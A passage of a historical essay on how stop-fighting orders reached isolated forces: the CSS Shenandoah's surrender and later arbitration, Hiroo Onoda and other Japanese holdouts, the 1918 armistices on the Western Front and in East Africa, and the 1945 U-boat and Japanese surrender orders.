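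Surrendering in California would have been quicker, but the officers did not expect a fair trial in an American court. The whalers would testify against them, and Northerners had been calling them pirates even during the war. According to Whittle, they wanted to surrender to a country strong enough to refuse an American demand to hand them over. In his undelivered letter, Bulloch similarly suggested that they come to Europe, warning that most of the officers could not safely go home under the terms of a recent American proclamation.

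Some of the crew preferred Australia to England, and Temple describes a petition from the officers to land at Cape Town, which Waddell refused. Coal was short, so they made nearly all of the 17,000-mile voyage under sail. They rounded Cape Horn in September, avoided contact with other ships, and reached Liverpool on 6 November, 96 days after they had disarmed.

### Why Britain released the crew

Waddell wrote to Lord Russell from Liverpool to surrender the ship. Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025) quotes his claim that he had fought until 28 June "in ignorance of the serious reverses sustained by our arms" and of the end of his government. His claim about the reverses was untrue. His officers had been writing about them since 22 June, and Whittle admits in his memoir that they knew. Waddell's claim that he did not know his government had fallen is easier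 to believe.

Adams asked Britain to hand over the ship. He argued that the *Shenandoah* had stopped being a lawful warship and become a pirate when its crew kept destroying whalers after hearing of Lee's surrender. In effect, he was accusing Waddell of the last of the five failures, which is understanding that he had to stop and refusing.

The British government consulted its law officers, who advised giving the ship to the United States. They found no case for piracy if Waddell's account was true, and presumed that the government had no evidence to contradict him. They saw no legal ground for keeping anyone on board without a criminal warrant. British subjects might have broken the Foreign Enlistment Act by joining a foreign navy, so the government ordered the release of everyone except them.

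On 8 November Captain Paynter of the Royal Navy lined up the crew and asked each man his nationality. Many claimed to come from the Southern states, though some had English, Scottish or Irish accents, and Paynter let everyone go. The American consul later counted more than half of the 137 people on his list as British. Temple swore that Waddell had sent marines round beforehand to tell the men to say they were Southerners, which Waddell denied.

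The law officers had only Waddell's account and two days to consider it, so his release was not a finding that he was innocent. Lord Clarendon, who had succeeded Russell as foreign secretary, told Adams that any American official with evidence of piracy could have taken it to a magistrate. Not all Americans sided with Adams either. The joke in a December *Harper's Weekly* cartoon depended on Waddell not having known the war was over. The cartoon showed him as Rip van Winkle, the man in the story who sleeps for twenty years, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *The Old Rip of the Shenandoah*.

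Adams then found Temple, who swore that the captain and crew of the *Susan Abigail* had told the *Shenandoah*'s crew the war was over. The Law Officers considered this on 9 January 1866 and again advised against a piracy prosecution. They reasoned that even if Temple was telling the truth, a jury might doubt that Waddell had believed such improbable news. If he had not believed it, he lacked the guilty mind (*mens rea*) required for piracy.

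They also pointed out that no newspaper or letter seemed to have confirmed what the captain told Waddell. In fact, the Shenandoah's officers had read newspapers that reported Lee's surrender and printed his letters, and had written about them in their journals. The newspapers and journals would have made a much stronger case than Temple's statement. But the defence could have used the newspapers too, because they also contained Davis's proclamation.

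### What the Geneva arbitrators decided

The United States also claimed compensation from Britain for the damage done by Confederate cruisers. Under the 1871 Treaty of Washington, the two countries sent these claims to five arbitrators in Geneva, who gave their decision in September 1872. The text is in the New Zealand Gazette's *Arbitration Award and Despatch*. The arbitrators agreed unanimously that Britain had not failed in its duties over the *Shenandoah* before the ship reached Melbourne. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after entering Hobson's Bay, Melbourne's harbour.

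The question was whether Britain had behaved as a neutral. The treaty barred a neutral country from letting either side use its ports to recruit men or increase its military strength, and required it to take reasonable care to prevent this. The *Shenandoah* had stayed in Melbourne from 25 January to 18 February 1865 for repairs and supplies. The Naval History and Heritage Command records that 42 stowaways boarded there and enlisted once the ship was outside Australian waters. Whittle maintained that officers had searched the ship and found nobody. Temple swore that officers knew about most of the men before the ship sailed.

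Britain argued that even 42 recruits would have added too little to the crew to make it liable for every later capture. According to its case in The Gazette, the ship had lost 24 officers and men in Melbourne, so it left with only about 20 more than it had when it arrived. The majority held Britain liable despite this argument.

Waddell made 29 of his 38 captures after Melbourne. Four of those 29 were whalers he seized in the Caroline Islands eight days before Lee surrendered, when nobody disputed that the war was still going on. Britain was responsible for those four on the same terms as for the eleven ships he took on 28 June. If he had stopped when he read the first newspapers, Britain would still have been liable for seven ships instead of 29.

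## Why did Hiroo Onoda fight on for 29 years?

Waddell disarmed his ship on the day a neutral captain told him the war was over. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, was told many times over 28 years that his war had ended, but he stopped fighting only when a former superior came and read him an order. Japan surrendered on 15 August 1945, and a printed order to stop fighting reached Onoda by the end of that year. The order therefore took at most four and a half months to reach him, and he fought on for another 28 years after it arrived.

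### Orders and training

The army conscripted Onoda in 1942. After he passed the officer examination, it sent him to the Futamata branch of the Nakano School for intelligence officers. The branch specialized in guerrilla war. Ordinary Japanese soldiers learned that surrender was a disgrace and death in battle an honour. According to *Sustaining the Will to Fight in Extreme Isolation* (Akutsu, 2026), Nakano instructors taught initiative, deception and survival, and staying alive could be an officer's duty if his mission required it.

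In December 1944 Onoda flew to the Philippines with 21 other new commandos. On 26 December Major Yoshimi Taniguchi sent him alone to Lubang, southwest of Manila, according to Barnett in Warfare History Network. Onoda was to destroy the airstrip and the harbour pier before the Allies landed, and to wage guerrilla war. He was not to surrender or kill himself under any circumstances. His superiors told him it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens we'll come back for you", according to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*.

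Unlike Pakenham, Onoda was not told what would end his authority to fight if his side lost, and he had no end date. The only ending his superiors mentioned was that the army would return.

Officers on Lubang who outranked Onoda stopped him from carrying out the demolitions, and American troops landed on 28 February 1945. He went into the mountains with Corporal Shoichi Shimada and two privates, Kinshichi Kozuka and Yuichi Akatsu. As the only officer, he took command.

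### The messages he rejected

| Date | Message | Why Onoda rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | A note from islanders that the war had ended on 15 August | Someone had recently fired on his group, which he thought would not happen in peacetime |
| Late 1945 | An air-dropped surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, commander of the Fourteenth Area Army | He found what he took for errors and concluded that the Americans had forged it |
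| Late 1940s and 1950s | Newspapers that search parties left behind | He thought the enemy had planted them to lure the group out |
| February 1952 | Air-dropped letters and photographs from the men's families | He took them for a trick; buildings in family photographs did not match his memory |
| 1954 and 1959 | Searches in which his elder brother Toshio took part | He thought these were enemy tricks too |
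| October 1972 to April 1973 | A search by officials, soldiers, relatives and veterans | His father thought that the recent police killing of Kozuka had convinced him he would be shot |
| By 1974 | News on a transistor radio | He treated broadcasts about the end of the war as propaganda |

Most of these reasons come from Onoda's own account, which several people who knew him dispute.

The photographs from Onoda's family were genuine, but the buildings looked wrong to him because his home town had been bombed and then rebuilt, according to *One Japanese Soldier Continued to Fight for 30 Years After WWII* (2022). He was checking the message against knowledge that was years out of date, so a skilled forgery based on old pictures might have convinced him more easily than the real photographs.

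Onoda interpreted the newspapers to fit his beliefs about the war rather than rejecting everything in them. Akutsu writes that he reinterpreted reports of American bases and Soviet technology in light of wartime propaganda and the expectation that Japan would win.

Onoda also took gunfire as evidence that the war was still going on, though his own group provoked much of it. The men raided farms, the farmers called for help, and armed police arrived. Shimada died in May 1954, when a Philippine Army unit on a training exercise ran into the group. In October 1972 police killed Kozuka while he and Onoda were going through farmers' supplies.

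The search that followed involved uniformed Filipinos, helicopters and big Alsatian dogs. The historian Trefalt writes in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975* (2003) that press photographs of the search strongly resembled scenes from a war. The searchers soon withdrew the dogs, fearing that they might drive Onoda to suicide.

Akatsu left the group in 1949 and surrendered the following year, which the others regarded as a betrayal. For 13 years after the searches of 1959 failed, nobody tried to reach Onoda. The Japanese government decided that he and Kozuka must have died in 1954, and announced jointly with the Philippine government that it would disregard further reports of them. Trefalt records that it then ignored international press reports in 1960 and 1962 that blamed Japanese stragglers for murder and assault on Lubang. Those 13 years are an example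 of the first of the five failures, in which nobody sends a stop order, though Onoda's case is usually cited as an example of the third, disbelief.

### A test that a real order could pass

A soldier who expects forged surrender orders can reason carefully and still never learn the truth. In probability theory, a message should change his mind only as far as it is likelier in peace than in war:

odds after = odds before × P(message | war over) ÷ P(message | war still on)

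Suppose, using invented numbers, that Onoda put the odds that the war was over at 1 to 9. If he thought the Americans were equally likely to drop leaflets in war or in peace, the odds would still be 1 to 9 after the hundredth leaflet. A message 50 times more likely in peace than in war would raise the odds to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%.

By this reasoning, Onoda should have given the radio much more weight than the leaflets. The Americans could easily have printed leaflets to fool a few men in the mountains, but inventing years of news broadcasts or staging a six-month search would have been absurdly expensive. His suspicion of the first leaflets is easy to defend, but his continued disbelief became harder to defend every year.

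To convince Onoda, Japan needed a message that it could still produce, that the Americans could not easily fake, and that he would accept. In 1972 people in Japan could only guess what he would accept. At least two people telephoned a newspaper to suggest playing a recording on Lubang of the Emperor saying that the war was over. A cartoonist imagined staging the return of the Japanese army. Shoichi Yokoi, a sergeant who had come out of hiding on Guam that January, proposed spraying the whole island with sleeping gas.

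Onoda turned out to require an order that came from his own chain of command and was delivered in person. The printed order of 1945 met the first condition, because Yamashita commanded the army to which Taniguchi's squadron belonged. But it didn't meet the second, and anyone with a printing press could use Yamashita's name more easily than the enemy could produce Taniguchi.

The test was not very good. If the Americans had captured Taniguchi, they might have forced him to read out an order. He might also have died. Onoda's formal superior, the division commander Lieutenant General Shizuo Yokoyama, already had. By 1974 Taniguchi had no authority to give orders anyway, because the Imperial Army no longer existed and he had become a bookseller. Onoda needed someone he recognized, and he did not ask what position that person now held.

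Taniguchi, the one man who could pass the test, had been to Lubang before. Trefalt lists him among those who joined the search of 1972–73. Onoda, who had not yet told anyone what he was waiting for, kept away from the searchers, and they never found him.

### Suzuki and Taniguchi

Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old university dropout, was the first to find out why Onoda had fought on. He had told friends that he was going to look for a panda, a yeti or Onoda. He pitched a tent on Lubang on 15 February 1974. Five evenings later, while Suzuki was cooking dinner, Onoda, in tattered clothes and carrying a rifle, called out to him from ten metres away.

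Suzuki said he was Japanese and that the war was over. In Trefalt's version, Onoda replied, "It isn't over for me." They talked into the small hours. Onoda would not eat Suzuki's tinned food until Suzuki had tried it, but he posed for photographs and let Suzuki handle the rifle. He took out his radio and talked knowledgeably about many subjects, including the discovery of Yokoi. At dawn he said he would surrender only if Taniguchi ordered him to in person.

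Suzuki took the news and later his photographs to the authorities, who sent for Taniguchi. The two men camped at the same spot on 4 March and waited. Onoda appeared on 9 March and stood to attention while Taniguchi read him an order. It had three points, according to Onoda's memoir, *No Surrender* (1974):

1. By imperial command, the Fourteenth Area Army had ceased all combat activity.
2. Military headquarters, in its command A-2003, relieved the Special Squadron of all military duties.
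3. Units and individuals under the squadron's command were to cease operations at once and report to the nearest superior officer. If they could not find one, they were to contact American or Philippine forces and follow their directives.

Taniguchi withdrew the assignment he had given Onoda 29 years earlier, in the same military form, rather than trying to prove that Japan had lost. The third point of his order also dealt with the ban on surrender, because Onoda could now put himself in the enemy's hands and still be obeying orders. According to the website Damn Interesting, Onoda wept openly when he understood what had happened.

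Taniguchi reached Onoda 17 days after Onoda's conversation with Suzuki. The next morning, Taniguchi stopped him from washing and shaving because Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine president, wanted to meet him as he was. A photograph in *Onoda of the Jungle* (Langbart, 2023) shows Onoda offering Marcos his sword on 11 March. Marcos pardoned him for everything he had done on the island.

### What happened to the islanders

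Onoda and his men together killed about 30 people on Lubang after the war. Trefalt puts the group's total at more than 30, and Damn Interesting reports that they also wounded about 100.

One victim was Emilio Viaña. According to Fulloon's SBS News article *Mia's uncle bled to death*, he was having lunch on 8 March 1951 near the field where he and his sons were growing sweet potatoes when a shot from the jungle severed an artery in his leg. His sons dragged him to safety and took him to town by canoe, but he died from loss of blood. The sons never finished their education in Manila because they had to come home and look after their mother and the younger children.

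Viaña's great-niece, the filmmaker Mia Stewart, has spent more than 15 years recording the islanders' memories for a documentary. Hunt's *Domitable Myth* describes an unfinished version of it. Relatives and neighbours told Stewart that the attackers shot Pelagio Tagle and then hacked him with a saw, and that Onoda killed Francisco Villar with a bolo, a kind of machete. People kept an early evening curfew until Onoda left. Some families could not afford to keep their children in school after he looted or burned their harvest. Stewart estimates that 60% or 70% of the people she interviewed have since died.

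Sources disagree on how much of this Onoda admitted. HistoryNet reports that his autobiography left out the killings that relatives described to Stewart, but Hunt writes that he openly admitted in it to killing civilians. The disagreement may come from how Onoda labeled the killings, since Akutsu finds that the autobiography presents these clashes as fights with guerrillas or enemy agents.

Accounts also differ on why Onoda's group burned farmers' crops. Onoda said the fires were meant to signal to Japanese forces that his group was still on duty. Trefalt writes that in the raid of October 1972, Onoda and Kozuka set a field alight to distract the farmers while looting their bags. The fire could have served both purposes.

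Many islanders reject the idea that Onoda was a soldier doing his duty. When he visited the town of Looc in 1996, after his wife had arranged a $10,000 scholarship donation to the local school, the council asked him to compensate the families of seven people. About fifty relatives of alleged victims protested the visit. But the islanders had no doubt that they had been living with a war. "If this is not war, what is it?" a young Filipino guide asked a Japanese reporter in 1972 while showing him the damaged fields.

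### Yokoi and Nakamura

More than 120 Japanese stragglers came out of hiding on various islands between 1947 and 1974, according to Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015). The two best known after Onoda hid for about as long as he did and caused far less harm.

Yokoi was a tailor before the army conscripted him. His orders on Guam were at least as strict as Onoda's, because his colonel had the regiment's flags destroyed and told the men to fight to the last man. But Yokoi gave up combat once only three of his group were left. He later lived alone in an underground shelter, weaving cloth and trapping animals, until local people found him in January 1972.

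On his return Yokoi said, "It is with much embarrassment that I return alive." Akutsu thinks he hid mainly out of shame, because capture would disgrace him and his family. An online history of the holdouts, *Japan*, reports that he told the police he had known for 20 years that the war was over but had been too frightened to give himself up. He could easily have felt both shame and fear. Two former holdouts from Guam, who had once had the same fear, flew out to assure him that nobody was going to kill him.

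Yokoi had therefore believed the news for about two decades without coming out. His case seems to fit only partly with the fifth failure, in which a unit understands a stop order and does not obey. To obey a stop order, a soldier in his position had to stop fighting and come out. Yokoi stopped fighting without being told, which made the people of Guam much safer. Leaflets that promised safety and an honourable return might have done more to bring him out than proof that the war had ended.

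Teruo Nakamura, on the Indonesian island of Morotai, seems never to have received the news. He was an indigenous Taiwanese who had joined the army while Taiwan was a Japanese colony. Early in 1945 the Japanese commanders on Morotai ordered their remaining troops into the jungle to feed themselves and carry on as guerrillas. Nakamura lived there with other holdouts, on and off, until the early 1950s. He later said he left because they threatened him, which they denied. When the others went home in 1956, they assumed he was dead.

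Nakamura grew vegetables in a fenced 20-by-30-metre plot. He had a rifle but did not hunt with it, in case someone heard the shot. After a pilot spotted his hut in 1974, a group of Indonesian soldiers learned the Japanese national anthem and trekked through the jungle for three days to reach him. On 18 December they surrounded him, singing it. The anthem was presumably meant to reassure him, but an enemy could have learned it too, so it hardly proved who they were. Nakamura was terrified, and at his first press conference he was still unsure that he was safe.

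### Could he not know, or would he not accept it?

Akutsu tries to explain why Onoda and Yokoi held out in such different ways. He starts from a model by RAND, an American research organization, that sorts the influences on a soldier's will to fight into 29 factors at five levels, from the individual to society. Neither man had a functioning unit or army, so Akutsu reduces the five levels to three: the individual's convictions, the military rules he has absorbed, and the values of his society. He then reconstructs each man's reasoning, mainly from their memoirs, and compares it with historians' work. He leaves out Nakamura to compare two men from the same core military culture who differed in rank and education.

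Akutsu concludes that military rules were the main thing that sustained Onoda, who had absorbed the chain of command so completely that he still obeyed it after the army had gone. Shame and a sense of obligation to family and community mattered more for Yokoi. Akutsu recommends that armies teach soldiers to recognize when fighting should end, and set up clear signals for it, which he calls "termination logic".

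This fits the way Onoda surrendered, but comparing two men who both held out cannot show why they did so when others with similar training did not. About forty other Japanese soldiers on Lubang stayed in the field until March 1946 and then surrendered. Trefalt reports that they remembered realizing the war was over. One Lubang veteran pointed out that plenty of other Nakano graduates had surrendered at the proper time, and said Onoda must have been a terrible intelligence officer if he needed thirty years to realize the war was over.

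The memoirs are a bigger problem because, as Trefalt warns, publishers, journalists and Onoda himself shaped his story for the Japanese public of 1974. Japan was in recession after the 1973 oil shock, and many people worried that prosperity had made them selfish. They wanted to read about an officer who had given up thirty years for his duty. The publisher Kōdansha won the bidding for his story and began to serialize it in a weekly magazine in May, two months after his return. At the book launch that autumn, Lubang veterans confronted Onoda and accused him of lying, and hotel staff threw them out.

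Akutsu cites Trefalt's book and answers this criticism by saying that he does not need every detail in the memoirs to be exact, because he uses them as evidence of how the men understood their situation. This is a fair answer if a memoir gets a date wrong or exaggerates a battle. It is much less convincing on the main point, because Onoda's critics say he misrepresented what he believed.

The most serious accusation came from Onoda's ghostwriter, Tsuda Shin, whom Trefalt calls Ikeda Shin. In 1976 Tsuda published a book about his time with Onoda, arguing that Onoda had known the war was over and had enjoyed killing. Hunt quotes an early English translation in which Onoda boasts of waiting until islanders walked in a line so he could hit two with one bullet. Tsuda also wrote that Onoda never described an incident the islanders had started. Tsuda had heard Onoda talk at length, but he was also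 selling a book and had already published one version of the story that he now disowned.

The radio and the newspapers also suggest that Onoda knew the war was over. By February 1974 he had even heard about Yokoi, whose discovery made news because the war had ended so long ago. On the other hand, he named a condition for surrendering and surrendered as soon as Taniguchi met it. If he had simply wanted to go on killing, he would have had no reason to walk up to Suzuki's tent. But he was 51 by then and had been alone since Kozuka's death. He may also have been looking for a way to stop without admitting that he should have stopped long before, and obeying Taniguchi let him say that he had never disobeyed anyone.

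*Unexpected returns* (Trefalt, 2001) describes the stragglers as men who "had not known, or had refused to believe" that the war had ended. Over the years, a soldier can also move from not knowing to refusing to believe. The Buzz's *Onoda, The Man Who Refused To Surrender* quotes Trefalt's suggestion that Onoda may have found it easier to convince himself that he didn't know. By 1974 he had lost two companions and killed people for his mission, and all of it would have been for nothing if the leaflets announcing the war's end were genuine.

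In 1945 Onoda probably thought the leaflets were forged. By 1974 he more likely knew that the war was over but would not accept that this released him from his orders. When Suzuki told him it had ended, Onoda said only that it was not over for him, and asked for his commander. He didn't call the news a lie, as he had with the leaflets.

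## How were scattered forces told to stop in 1918 and 1945?

Japan had to send an officer to read Onoda an order before he would stop. At the end of each world war, governments had to stop whole armies and fleets within hours or days, including units they could reach only by radio or through the enemy. Most of these forces stopped, but how long they took and what went wrong depended on how the order travelled and what reason they had to believe it.

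### The last morning on the Western Front

Germany and the Allies signed the armistice at 5:10 a.m. on 11 November 1918. Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies on the Western Front, telegraphed his commanders that fighting would stop along the entire front at 11 a.m. French time. According to the History Channel's *This Day In History*, the commanders ordered the fighting to continue through the morning.

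The 5 hours and 50 minutes between the signing of the armistice and the ceasefire were meant to give the news time to reach the front, according to History Learning's *November 11th 1918*. With telegraph lines and an intact chain of command, this was roughly long enough. But there were still more than 10,000 casualties that morning, according to Daily Kos' *The Last Day of World War One* (2015). History Learning reports 11,000 killed, which is probably the same total with the wounded and missing mistakenly counted as dead.

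Very little of this was fighting past the deadline, because nobody had to stop before 11. Some of it was bad luck. Jim Fox, a British soldier, remembered perhaps one shell an hour on his part of the front from six o'clock, until one killed a sergeant who had served since 1915. Elsewhere, commanders chose to attack. The American commander, John Pershing, thought the terms too soft and supported officers who wanted to keep attacking, according to History Learning Site. The US 89th Division had orders to take the town of Stenay that morning. Henry Gunther, an American, died charging a German machine-gun post at 10:59, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The 1918 Armistice with Germany*.

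History Learning Site also counts more than 1,100 casualties among US Marines crossing the river Meuse, and says they could have crossed unopposed after 11 a.m. on 11 November. This criticism is a little unfair, because the crossing began on the night of 10 November, before anyone had signed the armistice.

The attacks after 5:10 are harder to justify. Foch could have told his armies to stop attacking as soon as they heard about the armistice and to stop firing altogether at 11. Delaying the full ceasefire until 11 would still have protected units that got the news late, without giving the others nearly six more hours to attack. The Germans had already agreed to stop by then, which weakens the objection that they could have used the lull to strengthen their positions.

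### How the British told Lettow-Vorbeck

General Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck commanded the German force in East Africa. British, Portuguese and Rhodesian troops had chased him for thousands of kilometres without catching him, and by November 1918 he was in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. The armistice required German forces in East Africa to leave within a period the Allies would set, but his pursuers had to get the news to him. The British asked by telegram for the quickest way to reach him and suggested a despatch rider, according to the History of Government blog's *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018).

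His men were still fighting after the armistice. The Commonwealth War Graves Commission's *The Final Hour* dates the last battle to 12 November, when the Germans attacked a rubber factory at Kasama and captured a British despatch rider, who told them about the armistice. The Western Front Association's *November 1918 in East Africa* dates the shooting at the factory, by a river south of Kasama, to 13 November. A British farmer joined the defence with an elephant gun, and the noise apparently made the Germans think they were facing artillery.

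The British then passed on the news under a white flag. Their commander, Lieutenant General van Deventer, reported in his despatch that Lettow-Vorbeck received his terms on the morning of 14 November, and the National Army Museum also dates the ceasefire to that day. The Western Front Association says Lettow-Vorbeck accepted on 16 November, but the despatch is better evidence.

News about Lettow-Vorbeck took just as long to reach the British government. On 15 November it told Parliament that it had taken measures to inform him of the terms, according to Hansard (1918). Its latest report of his position was three days old, and it apparently did not know that he had already stopped fighting.

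Lettow-Vorbeck had good reason to suspect a trick, because the news came from an enemy who had failed to catch him, and a prisoner might say anything to be released. A second British source then confirmed the rider's story and brought definite terms. The Zhistorian's *The Last Days of World War I in Africa* identifies the messenger as Hector Croad, a British officer, and says Lettow-Vorbeck verified the armistice before he agreed to stop.

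Lettow-Vorbeck may also have accepted the news of the armistice easily because he misread it. According to the Western Front Association, he believed the conditions could not be unfavourable to Germany. Unlike Onoda, who had to accept that Japan had lost, he could believe in the armistice and still think Germany had done quite well.

He released his prisoners and marched his force to Abercorn, where he formally surrendered on 25 November, two weeks after the armistice. About 150 Europeans, 1,100 African soldiers and 1,000 carriers were with him, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war.

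### Dönitz's order to the U-boats

In May 1945 the German navy could send an order to all its submarines at once, but it could not tell which had received it. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler as head of state, ordered them on 4 May to stop fighting and return to base. The order took effect at 8 a.m. the next day, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic*.

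*Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511* (Hoheisel-Huxmann, 2000) quotes the British official history, which puts the broadcast at 3:14 p.m. and the number of boats in the Atlantic at 45. Many did not receive the broadcast, some ignored it, and only eight obeyed at once.

U-530, off New York, was one of the boats that missed the order. Germany's strongest long-wave station had stopped transmitting in mid-April, and the boat lost short-wave reception at the end of the month. The U.S. Navy's *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-530* (1945) describes attacks on three convoys between about 4 and 7 May. The crew fired eight torpedoes, six of them after the order had taken effect. All missed, and a ninth stuck in its tube.

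U-853 did more damage. At 5:40 p.m. on 5 May it torpedoed the American coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing 12 men. Dönitz's deadline had passed 15 hours and 40 minutes earlier, if it was in British time like the surrender in north-west Germany that began at the same hour. American ships sank the submarine, and on 6 May they also sank U-881 as it moved to attack an aircraft carrier. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks U-853 probably never got the order, while NOAA's *Mapping and Assessing Rhode Island’s Historic Submarines Using Synthetic Aperture Sonar* leaves open whether its captain ignored the order. No one from either submarine survived to say whether the order had arrived.

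Two more merchant ships were lost off Scotland on 7 or 8 May, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe*. The same history describes a failed attempt to recall an order. On 5 May Dönitz's staff apparently sent the codeword *Regenbogen* ("rainbow"), the signal for crews to scuttle their boats. Dönitz apparently withdrew it within eight minutes, but crews scuttled 87 boats that day. The codeword may not have prompted all of them, since crews had already scuttled 55 boats in the previous four days.

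Even troops close to home could miss the news. *The Final Stages of the Naval War in North-West Europe* (Burrough, 1948), a British admiral's official report, describes 4,000 German soldiers who landed at Eckernförde on 8 May 1945, unaware that the war was over and keen to keep fighting.

### Compliance the enemy could see

Another weakness of Dönitz's order of 4 May was that the Allies could not see whether a boat had obeyed it. Adalbert Schnee, the captain of U-2511, later described meeting a British cruiser a few hours after he received the order. He said he slipped past its escorts, came within 600 metres, carried out a practice attack without firing and left unnoticed. The historian Axel Niestlé argues that the two ships could not have met. Hoheisel-Huxmann defends the story but admits that he cannot prove it. If the story is true, the cruiser's crew could not have known that the submarine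 had stopped fighting, because they did not know it was there.

The Allies wrote the next order themselves. When Germany signed the general surrender on 7 May, they required its high command to transmit two messages to all submarines at sea. The text is in the National Archives' *Germany Surrenders Unconditionally* (1945). Each crew had to:

- surface immediately and stay on the surface
- report its position and boat number by radio, in plain language
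- fly a large black or blue flag by day and show navigation lights at night
- throw its ammunition overboard and make its torpedoes safe
- follow a set route to an Allied port, reporting position, course and speed every eight hours
- arrive in daylight, at least three hours before sunset in most areas

The transmitters would repeat the instructions every two hours until further notice, so a boat that spent most of the day submerged still had a good chance of hearing them.

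Staying on the surface was the most useful of these requirements. A submarine is protected mainly by being hard to find, so a captain who still meant to attack could hardly spend days on the surface broadcasting his position. Flying a flag proved little by itself, because he could easily do that and still attack. The position reports also let the Allies send an aircraft to check that the boat was there. Once the obedient boats had surfaced, the Allies could treat any submerged contact as a boat that had not heard the order or did not mean to obey it.

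The check exposed at least one lie. On 12 May the captain of U-234 radioed that he was heading for Halifax, Canada, but he was heading for Virginia because he expected the Americans to treat his crew better. An American destroyer escort intercepted him two days later.

Crews that were slow to follow the rules risked attack. According to Legion Magazine, a Canadian bomber had to pass over U-889 twice before the submarine's crew raised the black flag, and by then the airmen were arming their depth charges.

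Aircraft also could not see whether a crew had disarmed its torpedoes. One submarine came into Portland with ten torpedoes still aboard, according to a newspaper report of 12 May in Papers Past. The British put boarding parties on the 33 submarines that came into Loch Eriboll in Scotland, even though most had made the passage on the surface. The Naval Historical Society of Australia records that nobody questioned the need for the boarding parties.

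### Why some captains doubted the order

Requiring all messages to be sent uncoded helped the Allies check on the submarines, but it made the surrender order look less genuine. German captains were used to coded orders, and anyone could send an uncoded one.

On 10 May 1945 the Allies told the German high command to stop using codes, with a short exception for messages to the fleet. They then realized that German submarine crews in the Far East might not believe a plain-language order, and that the Japanese would probably stop the crews from leaving if they heard it. Burrough reports that the Allies let the Germans go on using codes to reach these submarines.

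A coded message was weaker proof that an order was genuine than the captains supposed. By then the Allies were reading German naval signals almost as fast as the Germans sent them, and someone who knows a cipher's settings can in principle use them to forge messages as well as read them. But the crews thought the code was secure, so a coded message could still convince them.

The captain of U-234, who was cut off from his headquarters, first heard of the surrender on 10 May and suspected an Allied deception. He contacted the captain of another submarine, U-873, who confirmed that the message was authentic.

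The captains of the two boats that went to Argentina also claimed to have doubted the order. U-530's captain, Otto Wermuth, said he did not entirely believe it because it carried the abbreviation of the U-boat command's operations staff, when he expected either one of certain other signatures or none. According to the U.S. Navy's report, the crew picked up the order on 15 or 16 May, but in an earlier interrogation Wermuth said 8 May and then changed it to 10 May. The U-boat Archive's *Resume of Interrogation of Lieut.(j.g.) Otto Wermuth* includes an American comment that he almost certainly knew the messages were real.

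His next actions support this. He had five working torpedoes left, and if he had thought the order was a trick, he would have had good reason to keep attacking. Instead he threw the torpedoes overboard, sailed for a country he thought was neutral, and wrecked his engines before entering Mar del Plata on 10 July.

Heinz Schaeffer, the commander of U-977, had left Norway only on 2 May. The U.S. Navy's *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-977* (1945) includes his statement that uncoded signals signed "Allied Committee" convinced him that the orders were illegitimate. He also told his interrogators that he no longer had any superiors and felt no duty to accept enemy orders without word from his own government. But he had concluded that Germany had lost, and on 10 May he let 16 of his men go ashore near Bergen. He reached Argentina on 17 August, after 107 days at sea, with all ten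 torpedoes aboard.

Both captains said they didn't follow the order because they didn't believe it, but their conduct fits a crew that understood the order and chose not to follow it. Like Waddell in 1865, they stopped fighting and picked the country where they expected the best treatment. Schaeffer blamed his decision on German propaganda that the victors would enslave and sterilize German men.

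The two submarines attacked nobody on the way, but their absence made investigators suspect them when the Brazilian cruiser *Bahia* exploded on 5 July, leaving only 34 survivors. The investigators eventually found that one of the cruiser's gunners had hit its depth charges during target practice.

Overall the recall worked well. Waller's *The U-Boats that Survived* (2014) counts 49 boats that surrendered from sea, including the two in Argentina, and four that their crews scuttled after 8 May. So 47 of these 53 boats, nearly nine in ten, surrendered without fleeing to Argentina. The exact proportion is uncertain because the Naval History and Heritage Command counts 52 surrenders at sea.

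### The emperor's voice and the princes' visits

In August 1945, Japan had millions of troops spread from Manchuria to the Pacific islands. The Allies wanted the order to stop fighting to come from the emperor, the person those troops would find hardest to disobey. Their message of 11 August, printed in ibiblio's *Japan Surrenders*, required him to command all Japanese forces, wherever they were, to stop fighting and give up their arms. Japan agreed on 14 August.

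The emperor's announcement went out by radio at noon the next day, according to the National Archives of Japan's *The Imperial rescript ending the War* (a rescript is a formal imperial statement). The new prime minister, Prince Higashikuni, soon told soldiers more directly, in a broadcast reported by Time magazine, that "the decision has been taken to cease fire and return to peace".

When American officials drafted a surrender proclamation for the Japanese emperor, they considered what a genuine order would look like. They changed "I" to the royal "we" to match Japanese custom, according to the Office of the Historian's *SWNCC 21 Series*. Wermuth's complaint about the signature shows why such details matter, even if he was only looking for an excuse.

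Officers overseas might still suspect that the emperor's broadcast was a forgery, or that ministers had forced him to make it. He therefore sent three imperial princes to the main headquarters abroad: Takeda to Manchuria, Asaka to China and Kan'in to the southern armies. They confirmed to the commanders in person that the decision was his.

The princes took the order to stop fighting to army commanders in person, as Taniguchi later did with Onoda. Each prince had to convince only a few senior officers, who could then pass the order down a chain of command that their troops already trusted. This worked only where the chain still existed, so it did little for men such as Onoda, whose army had broken up months before.

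The formal general order to the armed forces followed on 2 September. According to WW2DB's *Imperial Rescript for Surrender*, it threatened severe punishment for any delay in obeying.

### What the successful recalls had in common

| Recall | Channel | Reason to believe it | Delay | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1918 | Telegraph, then the chain of command | It came from the soldiers' own officers | 5 hours 50 minutes from signing to ceasefire | More than 10,000 casualties that morning, mostly in lawful fighting |
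| East Africa, 1918 | Captured despatch rider, then a white flag | A second British source confirmed it and brought terms | 3 days to the ceasefire, 14 to the surrender | Fighting on 12 or 13 November |
| German submarines, 1945 | Radio, repeated every two hours under the second order | Familiar codes and signatures, or another captain's word | From hours to about 12 days | At least three ships lost after the first order; four boats scuttled after 8 May; two went to Argentina |
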